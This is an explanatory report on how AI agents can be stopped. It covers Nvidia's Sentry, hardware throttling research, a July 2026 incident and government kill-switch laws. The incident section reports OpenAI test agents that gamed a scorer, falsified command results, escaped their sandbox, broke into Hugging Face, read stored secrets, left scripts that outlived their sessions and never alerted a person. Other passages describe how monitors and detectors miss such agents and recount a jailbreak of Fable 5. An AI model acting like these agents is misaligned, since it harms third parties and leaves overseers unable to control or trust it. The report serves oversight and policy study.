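Sentry can detect that an agent is contacting a forbidden server or claiming an authority it doesn't have. Operators can add AI models that look for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. But Sentry can't reliably detect when a permitted action is a mistake. Summer Yue had given her agent access to her email, so a rule that allowed this access would have let the deletions through. A rule that required her approval for every deletion would have stopped them, if someone had thought to write it.

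Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* also says, more generally, that the platform won't automatically keep a model from lying or making errors, and that each organisation has to write its own rules. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch, despite the headline.

Sentry covers only the traffic that passes through its own hardware, so a copy of the agent on another machine would keep running. A script the agent has already started may not need the model or the network, so it could keep deleting files on the server until someone ended it or switched the server off.

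### Nvidia's claim of milliseconds

Nvidia says Sentry quarantines and stops an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details behind the claim, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it by early December 2026. The figure also doesn't account for any harm the agent does before it tries to cross the boundary.

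Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that Nvidia tested OpenShell in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. In these sessions, agents tried to gain permission to change a protected collection of code. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the agents' proposals and wrongly approved one proposal that included this permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting rule before it took effect, and no agent changed the code.

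The result is a good reason to have a second check that works differently from the first, but it is weak evidence that an agent can't get through. An attack that succeeds in one session out of five would still fail in all twelve about 7 percent of the time. Also, the experiment tested the software sandbox, so it provides no evidence about Sentry's speed.

Anyone can download OpenShell. Sentry is an optional part of the design and, according to HotHardware, was available only on Nvidia's own servers at launch. On 21 October, Nvidia said the full architecture was available, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). The banks BBVA and Santander were exploring it. It is hard to tell how many companies use Sentry. For example, the head of Scale AI said Scale AI was using the reference design, but Biometric Update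 describes the company as still working towards an integration.

### Why a smaller or slower cache holds a model back

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and colleagues leave the agent connected but slow its model. Their method depends on how a chip handles a request. The model first reads the prompt, processing many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and then writes the answer one token at a time. In both phases, the chip multiplies the tokens by the model's weights, which it fetches in blocks from main memory. The L2 cache, a smaller and faster memory on the chip, holds recently used blocks for all the chip's cores.

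While the model is reading, the cores repeatedly reuse the same blocks. If the cache shrinks, it loses blocks the cores still need, and the chip has to fetch them from main memory again. A longer delay for each piece of data hardly matters, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait.

The chip does much less arithmetic with each weight when writing than when reading. In the main tests, it applied each weight to 4,096 tokens at a time when reading but only 128 when writing, one for each of the 128 requests it was answering together. The cores soon run out of other work during writing, so any added delay leaves them idle. Cache size makes little difference because writing reuses much less data.

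Ma and colleagues tested this in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a graphics chip cycle by cycle, using a model of Nvidia's A100. They selected four restrictions out of about ten. The table shows the results of cutting a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or making the delay eight times longer. The last column shows how long the chip took to reach its new steady speed.

| Restriction | Performance lost in reading | Performance lost in writing | Settling time (reading) |
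|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | Not measured |
| Fewer L2 responses per second | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

The modelled chip runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, so 5,000 cycles take about 4 microseconds and 80,000 take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds for the longer time, apparently by mistake. Shrinking the cache takes longest to work fully because data already in the closed-off part stay usable until new data replace them.

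The circuits would be small, since each restriction needs at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), and most of the designs copy mechanisms that processors already use. Software couldn't change the settings. Ma and colleagues also estimated the effect on three complete models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, by adding up the simulated times of their main calculations, and found the same pattern. But nobody has built the circuits into a chip, and the exact figures could differ on newer hardware.

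### What an 80 percent cut means

A chip that has lost 80 percent of its performance runs at a fifth of its normal speed, so a one-hour computation takes five hours but still finishes. If an agent needs an hour at normal speed to find a way into a company's network, the slowdown gives the company four more hours to notice the agent.

One restriction alone often gives less time than that. Suppose the model spends 10 minutes of the hour reading and 50 writing. Shrinking the cache makes the reading take 50 minutes but barely affects the writing, so the job takes about 1 hour 42 minutes. Lengthening the delay instead makes the job take about 4 hours 20 minutes. An operator would have to apply both restrictions to come close to five hours.

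The cut in speed also applies only to the model. If an agent normally spends 30 minutes on model output and 30 minutes running commands on an ordinary processor, a fivefold slowdown of the model makes the job take three hours instead of five. Very short actions remain dangerous, because a model that normally needs three seconds to write the command that deletes a database would still need only fifteen.

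An agent might try to make up the lost speed by rewriting the programs that run its model. Ma and colleagues think it could gain little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available resources. If the agent switched to a smaller model instead, it would become less capable, which is what they intend. Moving to a faster chip is a more obvious way to regain speed. Software that distributes requests among servers might even do this automatically, because it would treat the slowed chip as overloaded.

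### Waiting for the detector

Both designs can act very quickly once they receive a signal, but something has to recognise the danger first. Sentry relies on rules and monitors to detect it. Ma and colleagues leave detection outside the scope of their paper but mention two possibilities. The chip itself could classify the model's behaviour, which would require a better understanding of what happens inside models, or a trusted authority could send a signed command, much as in Petrie's chip licences.

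Even a fast detector is much slower than these circuits. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that the security company CrowdStrike has cut the running time of a model for security decisions to 50 milliseconds, which is almost 900 times as long as the slowest settling time in the simulations. If a person has to review the case, the delay grows to minutes or hours. OpenAI took days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so making the circuit a few microseconds faster would not have helped Hugging Face.

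The detector's accuracy matters more than the interrupt's speed here. The classifier in Chen and colleagues' test missed almost all the harmful runs, so a fast interrupt would have been of little use. A more sensitive detector may raise too many false alarms. If a server runs 2,000 agents that each send 500 requests to their model per day, and the detector wrongly flags one request in 10,000, Sentry would quarantine agents without cause about 100 times a day. The operator would probably raise the threshold or turn off the automatic response.

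Fixed rules cause fewer such errors because they check facts, such as whether an agent contacted a forbidden server, and don't require judging its intentions. However, they cover only dangers that someone foresaw. It therefore makes sense to quarantine an agent immediately if it breaks a rule, but to investigate first if a classifier flags it.

### Slowing an agent or halting it

Ma and colleagues argue that a graded response suits uncertain threats better than a complete shutdown, which also disrupts other work on the chip. Their argument is plausible, but a simple calculation shows that slowing an agent isn't necessarily a good compromise.

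Suppose an alarm is right one time in ten. A sound agent does work worth 10 per minute, and a misbehaving one does damage worth 200 per minute. On average,

- letting the agent continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 per minute
- slowing it to a fifth of its speed is worth −2.2 per minute
- halting it is worth 0.

Halting is the best choice here. If the damage were only 50 per minute, letting the agent continue would be worth 4, slowing it 0.8 and halting it 0, so the operator should let it continue. If useful work and damage both shrink in proportion to the agent's speed, slowing it is never better than both other options.

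Slowing the agent becomes worthwhile if halting it would itself do harm. Suppose the damage is again 200, a sudden halt causes a loss of 50 because it leaves a transfer of records half finished, and the operator needs 12 minutes to check the alarm. Slowing the agent during the check causes a loss of 12 × 2.2, or about 26, plus an average of 5 because the operator still has to halt it in one case in ten. The total is about 31, compared with 50 for halting at once. Slowing might also reduce the damage by a larger proportion than it reduces the speed, for instance if it gives staff time to change a password before the agent can use it.

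The choice also depends on who shares the chip. In the simulations, the memory restrictions slowed language models far more than they slowed most of six unrelated programs. But the restrictions don't distinguish between users of the same model. If the chip is answering 128 requests together and one comes from a suspicious agent, the other 127 slow down too. Sentry can isolate one agent, so it is the better tool if the operator knows which agent is causing the problem.

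Throttling suits cases where suspicion falls on the model itself and thousands of agents depend on it. Halting them all could interrupt payrolls and hospital records over what might be a false alarm. An operator could instead slow the model on every chip while staff investigate, with a time limit after which the chips stop unless someone decides otherwise. Without the limit, a slowed agent that nobody investigates would finish the same work a few hours later.

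## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and who could stop it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI controlled the servers that ran the agents' models and could have cut the agents off at any time, but OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, each published a detailed account on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report includes a dated list of events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. They left most of the reading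 to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and expect that it made errors they didn't catch. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of what its staff knew, and when, comes from the company itself.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without some of the safeguards in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged advice on an improvised message board. The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR believes they did so mainly to find out how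 the scorer worked.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through a shared internal service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

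On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some evaluations. It brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had internet access and a new message board.

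Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. But the responders on 27 June had identified it, so some people at the company knew about it two weeks before the attack.

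Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing its surroundings when the intended tools didn't work. If the company had stopped the run, fixed one flaw and started again, as it did in July, new agents would probably have looked for another flaw. Stopping a run like this helps only if someone uses the time to find out why the agents misbehaved.

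### From the first command to the lockout

At 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single program there to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. They included the most important coordinators of the attack, and by early that day all eleven coordinators METR's analysis had identified were gone. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an external process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Nothing suggests that anyone did this because of the attack. The remaining agents carried on, and shortly after midnight on 13 July they downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code.

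Hugging Face shut the agents out that day. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's rented environment as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and says the company detected the attack largely with its own AI. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had notified law enforcement.

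The lockout worked without this knowledge because Hugging Face only had to reject the agents' credentials. This didn't require the agents' cooperation, but it left them running. One of them concluded from the error messages that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets. Some were credentials for the security tool's sensors, which might have helped an agent interfere with the tool. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent did so.

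On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, the two companies could have connected the attack to OpenAI three days earlier by comparing their evidence.

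The table lists the main halts. None of them ended all the activity at once.

| Date | Who acted | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI | The shared service and some evaluations | The evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 12 July | Unknown | A large share of the agents on the message board | The other agents' work inside Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | The agents themselves, on OpenAI's servers |
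| 19–20 July | OpenAI | The ExploitGym test | Other work with the same models |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | All work with the main model and closely related ones | GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's products |

### Control without knowledge

Hugging Face locked the attacker out about two days after the first command ran on its servers. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack nine days after that command and 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

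Hugging Face knew it was under attack but couldn't halt the agents, because they ran on someone else's servers. OpenAI, which could halt them, hadn't connected them to the attack. That summer, lawmakers were discussing a legal power to order a stop, but it would have been of little use until someone knew who should receive the order. Nvidia's Sentry, announced two months later, might have blocked some of the agents' outgoing connections, but only if its rules covered the route they took.

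OpenAI took longer to learn of another case, the unauthorised access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The company found out only in August, more than six weeks later. A company that learns of an intrusion that late can still repair some of the damage, but it can no longer interrupt the agent.

### No agent called a person

The agents themselves could have raised the alarm. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. One explained why it went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had a model search all the transcripts for agents that thought of telling a person. The search found between three and six, but none told anyone. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

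The agents did sometimes stop for each other, using in-band messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO" on their message board. One agent found that it could send email from the environment it had broken into, and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. The convention failed in other cases. One agent announced a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

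A person who knew about the board might have been able to post an order to stop there. Some agents might have obeyed, since many took assignments from the board without much deliberation. But anyone could post under any name, and by 13 July several agents had started signing important messages cryptographically, after one had accidentally impersonated another. The agents might then have taken an unsigned order from a person for another impersonation.

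A detector that relied on the agents' records could also have been misled. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those METR examined, showed signs that the agent had falsified the result of a command. These cases were small tests, and the false results were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had provided. The two statements may concern different logs. A trigger is more reliable if it also uses evidence the agent can't write, such as network traffic recorded on separate equipment.

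### What a halted agent leaves behind

Stopping an agent doesn't retrieve data it has already sent or invalidate passwords it has stolen. When OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the agents had long since copied private data out of Hugging Face. A stolen password remains valid until its owner changes it, so Hugging Face had to replace credentials for its cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, among others.

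Some agents also left scripts behind to find out how the scorer worked, because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The scripts were meant to wait for the scorer to open a certain file and then post a message to the board. At least a few worked. A monitor that watched only active agents would not have detected this activity, because the agents that wrote the scripts had already shut down.

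Notes can have a similar effect. The agent that started the main message board was running out of budget when a new agent with the same task appeared. The first agent gave the new one a file of its findings, and the new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator control of it.

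Unlike the models in Palisade's tests, which got around a shutdown to finish their own task, several of these agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget wrote that its sacrifice was rational because it expected to fail its task anyway. An agent like this doesn't have to resist shutdown for its work to survive, because other agents have a copy of the work. Methods for making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown would not necessarily change that.

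To stop the activity, OpenAI had to remove both the agents and what connected them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and ended six of the agents' programs. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting again and cut off outgoing network traffic. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main model and its close relatives. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version still running, even though it owned the models and had been looking for them.

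### Copies and other providers

About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. As far as the two accounts show, the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI alone could stop almost the whole attack. An agent whose model anyone can download would be much harder to stop, because someone would have to stop each copy separately and nobody has a list of the copies.

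If one provider closes an agent's account, the agent program can switch to another company's model without starting again, because it keeps the conversation, notes and passwords in its own files. If a program uses three providers one after another and each takes two days to recognise the misuse, the attack lasts six days unless the first provider warns the others.

Similarly, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI used the same message board as agents running the research model, and at least one GPT-5.6 agent reproduced an attack that the research model's agents had developed. Switching off only the research model would have left the GPT-5.6 agents with everything its agents had posted.

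One way around this is to halt the machine that runs the agent program. This works for any model, but someone has to find the machine, and there may be several. The target can also shut the agent out, as Hugging Face did. A lockout applies to every copy and every provider at once, and the defender doesn't have to locate them. But it protects only one target. While Hugging Face was revoking credentials on 13 July, agents were taking control of OpenAI's own shared service.

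### Stopping when in doubt

OpenAI has since changed its rules to favor stopping when in doubt. A monitoring model reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system, similar to a dead man's switch, that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

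Such a rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so a pause would have been due by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the notification had also taken half an hour. The agents didn't read the 956 secrets until 14:43. On 27 June, the staff on call would have had to show that the alert was harmless. Instead, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after studying the incident, and no outsider appears to have checked it. A monitor that finds a known attack in old records may miss a new one. The rule will also interrupt harmless experiments, and staff who must pause valuable work several times a week may become quicker to dismiss alerts as false.

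The company is building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of task, agent or workload. It is also specifying who may decide to pause an activity, isolate a system or restart it. The need for such tools suggests that in July its ability to halt agents "at any time" was limited, even though it controlled the servers. It could have cut the power, but it had no quick way to halt one kind of agent everywhere and leave the rest running.

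### Stops in 1,213 other incidents

The 1,213 incidents that Perez retained show how often people stop a harmful AI system better than a single incident can. No one stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. His two language models coded each incident independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. Among other things, they recorded whether anyone had stopped the system, whether a stop would have been feasible and, if so, what had been missing.

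What was missing depended on the harm and the system:

- For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. Imagine a website that publishes an AI-generated lie about someone. The site can delete the page in seconds, but the victim may have no quick way to make it do so.
- For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity. Imagine a delivery robot that blocks an ambulance and has no button that a bystander could press.

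If this pattern is right, a law that lets officials order a stop would help most with the first group. In the second group, the order would often go to someone who had no way to carry it out.

The figures have several weaknesses. Two models can agree because both misread the same vague news story in the same way. Journalists may also leave out a stop that took place, since they write more about the harm than about how it ended. If an operator halts an agent before it does any damage, there is usually nothing to report. The sample therefore probably contains too few successful stops, so the 80 percent shouldn't be read as the failure rate of stops in general. It is also hard to judge from a short description whether a stop that never happened would have been feasible.

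A simple count of stops also ignores how late they came. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably count as stopped because Hugging Face ended it, but the agents had already taken the company's code. The attack also differs from the usual pattern for agentic systems. OpenAI had the authority and most of the technical means to halt its own agents, but the staff who saw the first signs did not think they were serious enough to justify doing so.

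## Government orders and laws to shut a model down

A government may want to force a company to stop an AI system when the company's own staff see no reason to. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took two AI models off the market. It was worried about misuse, not about an agent that had escaped control, and the developer, Anthropic, complied the same day. Lawmakers have since proposed general powers to stop AI systems, which would have to work in harder cases than this one.

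### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, which was for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each exchange and passed requests about subjects such as hacking to a weaker model.

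Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government has not published the directive, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated.

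The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the announcement that access was off came the same day, so the withdrawal took less than seven hours. It may have been much quicker, since the company was given 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

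### The dispute over the evidence

The government believed that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Its letter gave no details, and as of 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt essentially all new releases of the most advanced models if the same standard applied to every company.

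The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the reported ability from attackers, because they could have used another model. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has not published its account. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and officials who had to decide within days could hardly know whether the same technique would release more of the model's abilities on other code.

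### The return in stages

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive. In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

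Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

A factory's safety standard specifies how a stopped machine may be restarted, but no rule specified what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The company had to work out the conditions with officials while its customers waited. Perez points out that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for restarting it.

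Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Governments could use such a scale to decide in advance on a threshold for ordering a stop. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first point.

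### An easy case for a shutdown

The withdrawal shows that a provider can cut off access to a hosted model within hours. Customers can't keep the model running because it runs on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control.

But no agent was resisting, and as far as is known, nobody had a copy of the model outside the provider's control. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the model, and the order would have stopped only Anthropic's service.

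The directive also restricted who could use the models, not what agents were doing. A customer's agent program that had been using Fable 5 could have continued its task with Claude Opus 4.8, which the directive didn't cover. This would be acceptable if only Fable 5 was dangerous, but not if the danger lay in the agent's task or in passwords it had already collected.

The cut-off was also much wider than the government had asked for. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would have spared Americans the cut-off in June, but would also make it easier for a government to cut off foreigners in future.

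### Forty instruments and seven binding requirements

Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven include a binding requirement to be able to stop a system. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

The United States has no general law on stopping AI. Perez writes that state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. An executive order on advanced AI, signed shortly before the June directive, does not specify who may halt a model, and its section on new models rules out any reading that would authorize compulsory licensing. The government has also relied on voluntary agreements. That summer, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under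 protest at the government's request.

Several proposals would change this, including the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table compares it with five other measures.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it | The same person | Law, but the duty applies only from December 2027 |
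| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Companies that develop or provide automated services | A government agency, if people are in urgent danger | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of very large models, for all copies they control | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers, for their most expensive models | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Proposed |
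| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | The company | Proposed |
| California's executive order of 18 September 2026 | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Expert panel to consider a kill switch |

The European rule depends on what a system is for. Its "high-risk" category covers uses such as selecting job applicants or running critical infrastructure, so an ordinary email assistant like Summer Yue's would normally fall outside it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

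According to Mondaq, European authorities can order the withdrawal of a high-risk system in some circumstances. It is unclear how this would work if the system runs on servers outside the EU but causes harm inside it.

South Korea's act allows an agency to request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The power therefore covers a care robot that is injuring a patient, but apparently not an agent that causes only financial harm, such as by emptying bank accounts.

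California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from starting to train a very large model until they could carry out a "full shutdown". This meant ending the training and halting every copy and modified version under the developer's control. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer would have had no way to shut those down.

### No duty to rehearse

None of these measures appears to require a company to practice stopping its system. The EU AI Act comes closest, because providers must test whether a high-risk system meets the act's requirements, which include the ability to halt it, but the act does not require regular drills. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits and on-site inspections only after the government has ordered a stop and the company has confirmed that it complied.

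A company could therefore comply for years without ever running its shutdown procedure. In an emergency, it might discover that the procedure misses a data centre opened the year before, or that only one employee has the password.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks, the security software company that did the survey, had forecast 60 percent. It has an interest in a high figure, but even half of 79 percent would be a large gap.

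### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power and its provider offers it to outside customers and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The government could change these definitions by rule.

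A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that under the bill the company would carry out a government order, and officials could not shut down a model themselves. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities.

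The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no damage. They include sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend.

The June directive would probably not have met this condition, because a person had got past Fable 5's safeguards and nobody had reported any harm. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI might have invoked this exclusion in July, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Officials could have replied that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet.

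Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That may be reasonable for a full account, but an agent can do all its damage within hours. If the first report arrives two weeks later, an order to stop the agent can only prevent a repeat.

The maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $20 million a day. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from its model would lose about $100 million a day in revenue during a shutdown, five times the fine. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which may be a more serious threat than the fine.

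After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and notify users where practicable. Most of the instruments in Perez's survey seem to offer less. But the bill doesn't set out what a company must do before it can switch the model back on, which was the main question in June.

### The emergency button and California's panel

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it.

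On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that an open-ended duty would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for a program that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

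On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. Paul's objection is a good reason for a threshold like the one in the House bill, but it isn't a reason to oppose requiring a switch for the few largest models.

Neither approach became law before the congressional elections in November. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* still treated the measures as proposals after 28 September. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reported that both chambers expected to be away for all of October. There seem to be no reports of a vote on any of the bills since, and those that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January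 will lapse.

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that set up a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety. According to The Indian Express (2026), the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems and study how one could work. The order doesn't require any company to build one, and it is more cautious than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

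### The case for a legal duty

Such a law may still be needed even though Anthropic already had the means to withdraw Fable 5, because cutting off all customers is the simplest kind of stop. In July, OpenAI had no quick way to halt one type of agent everywhere while leaving the rest of its work running. A legal duty could make companies build tools for this before they need them, including companies that doubt they ever will.

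A law could also replace improvised orders with a procedure. LawAI argues that even if the June decision was right, the government was apparently caught by surprise and scrambled to use powers not designed for advanced AI, with no due process for the company. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the law for doing so is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

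### Disruption of services that depend on the model

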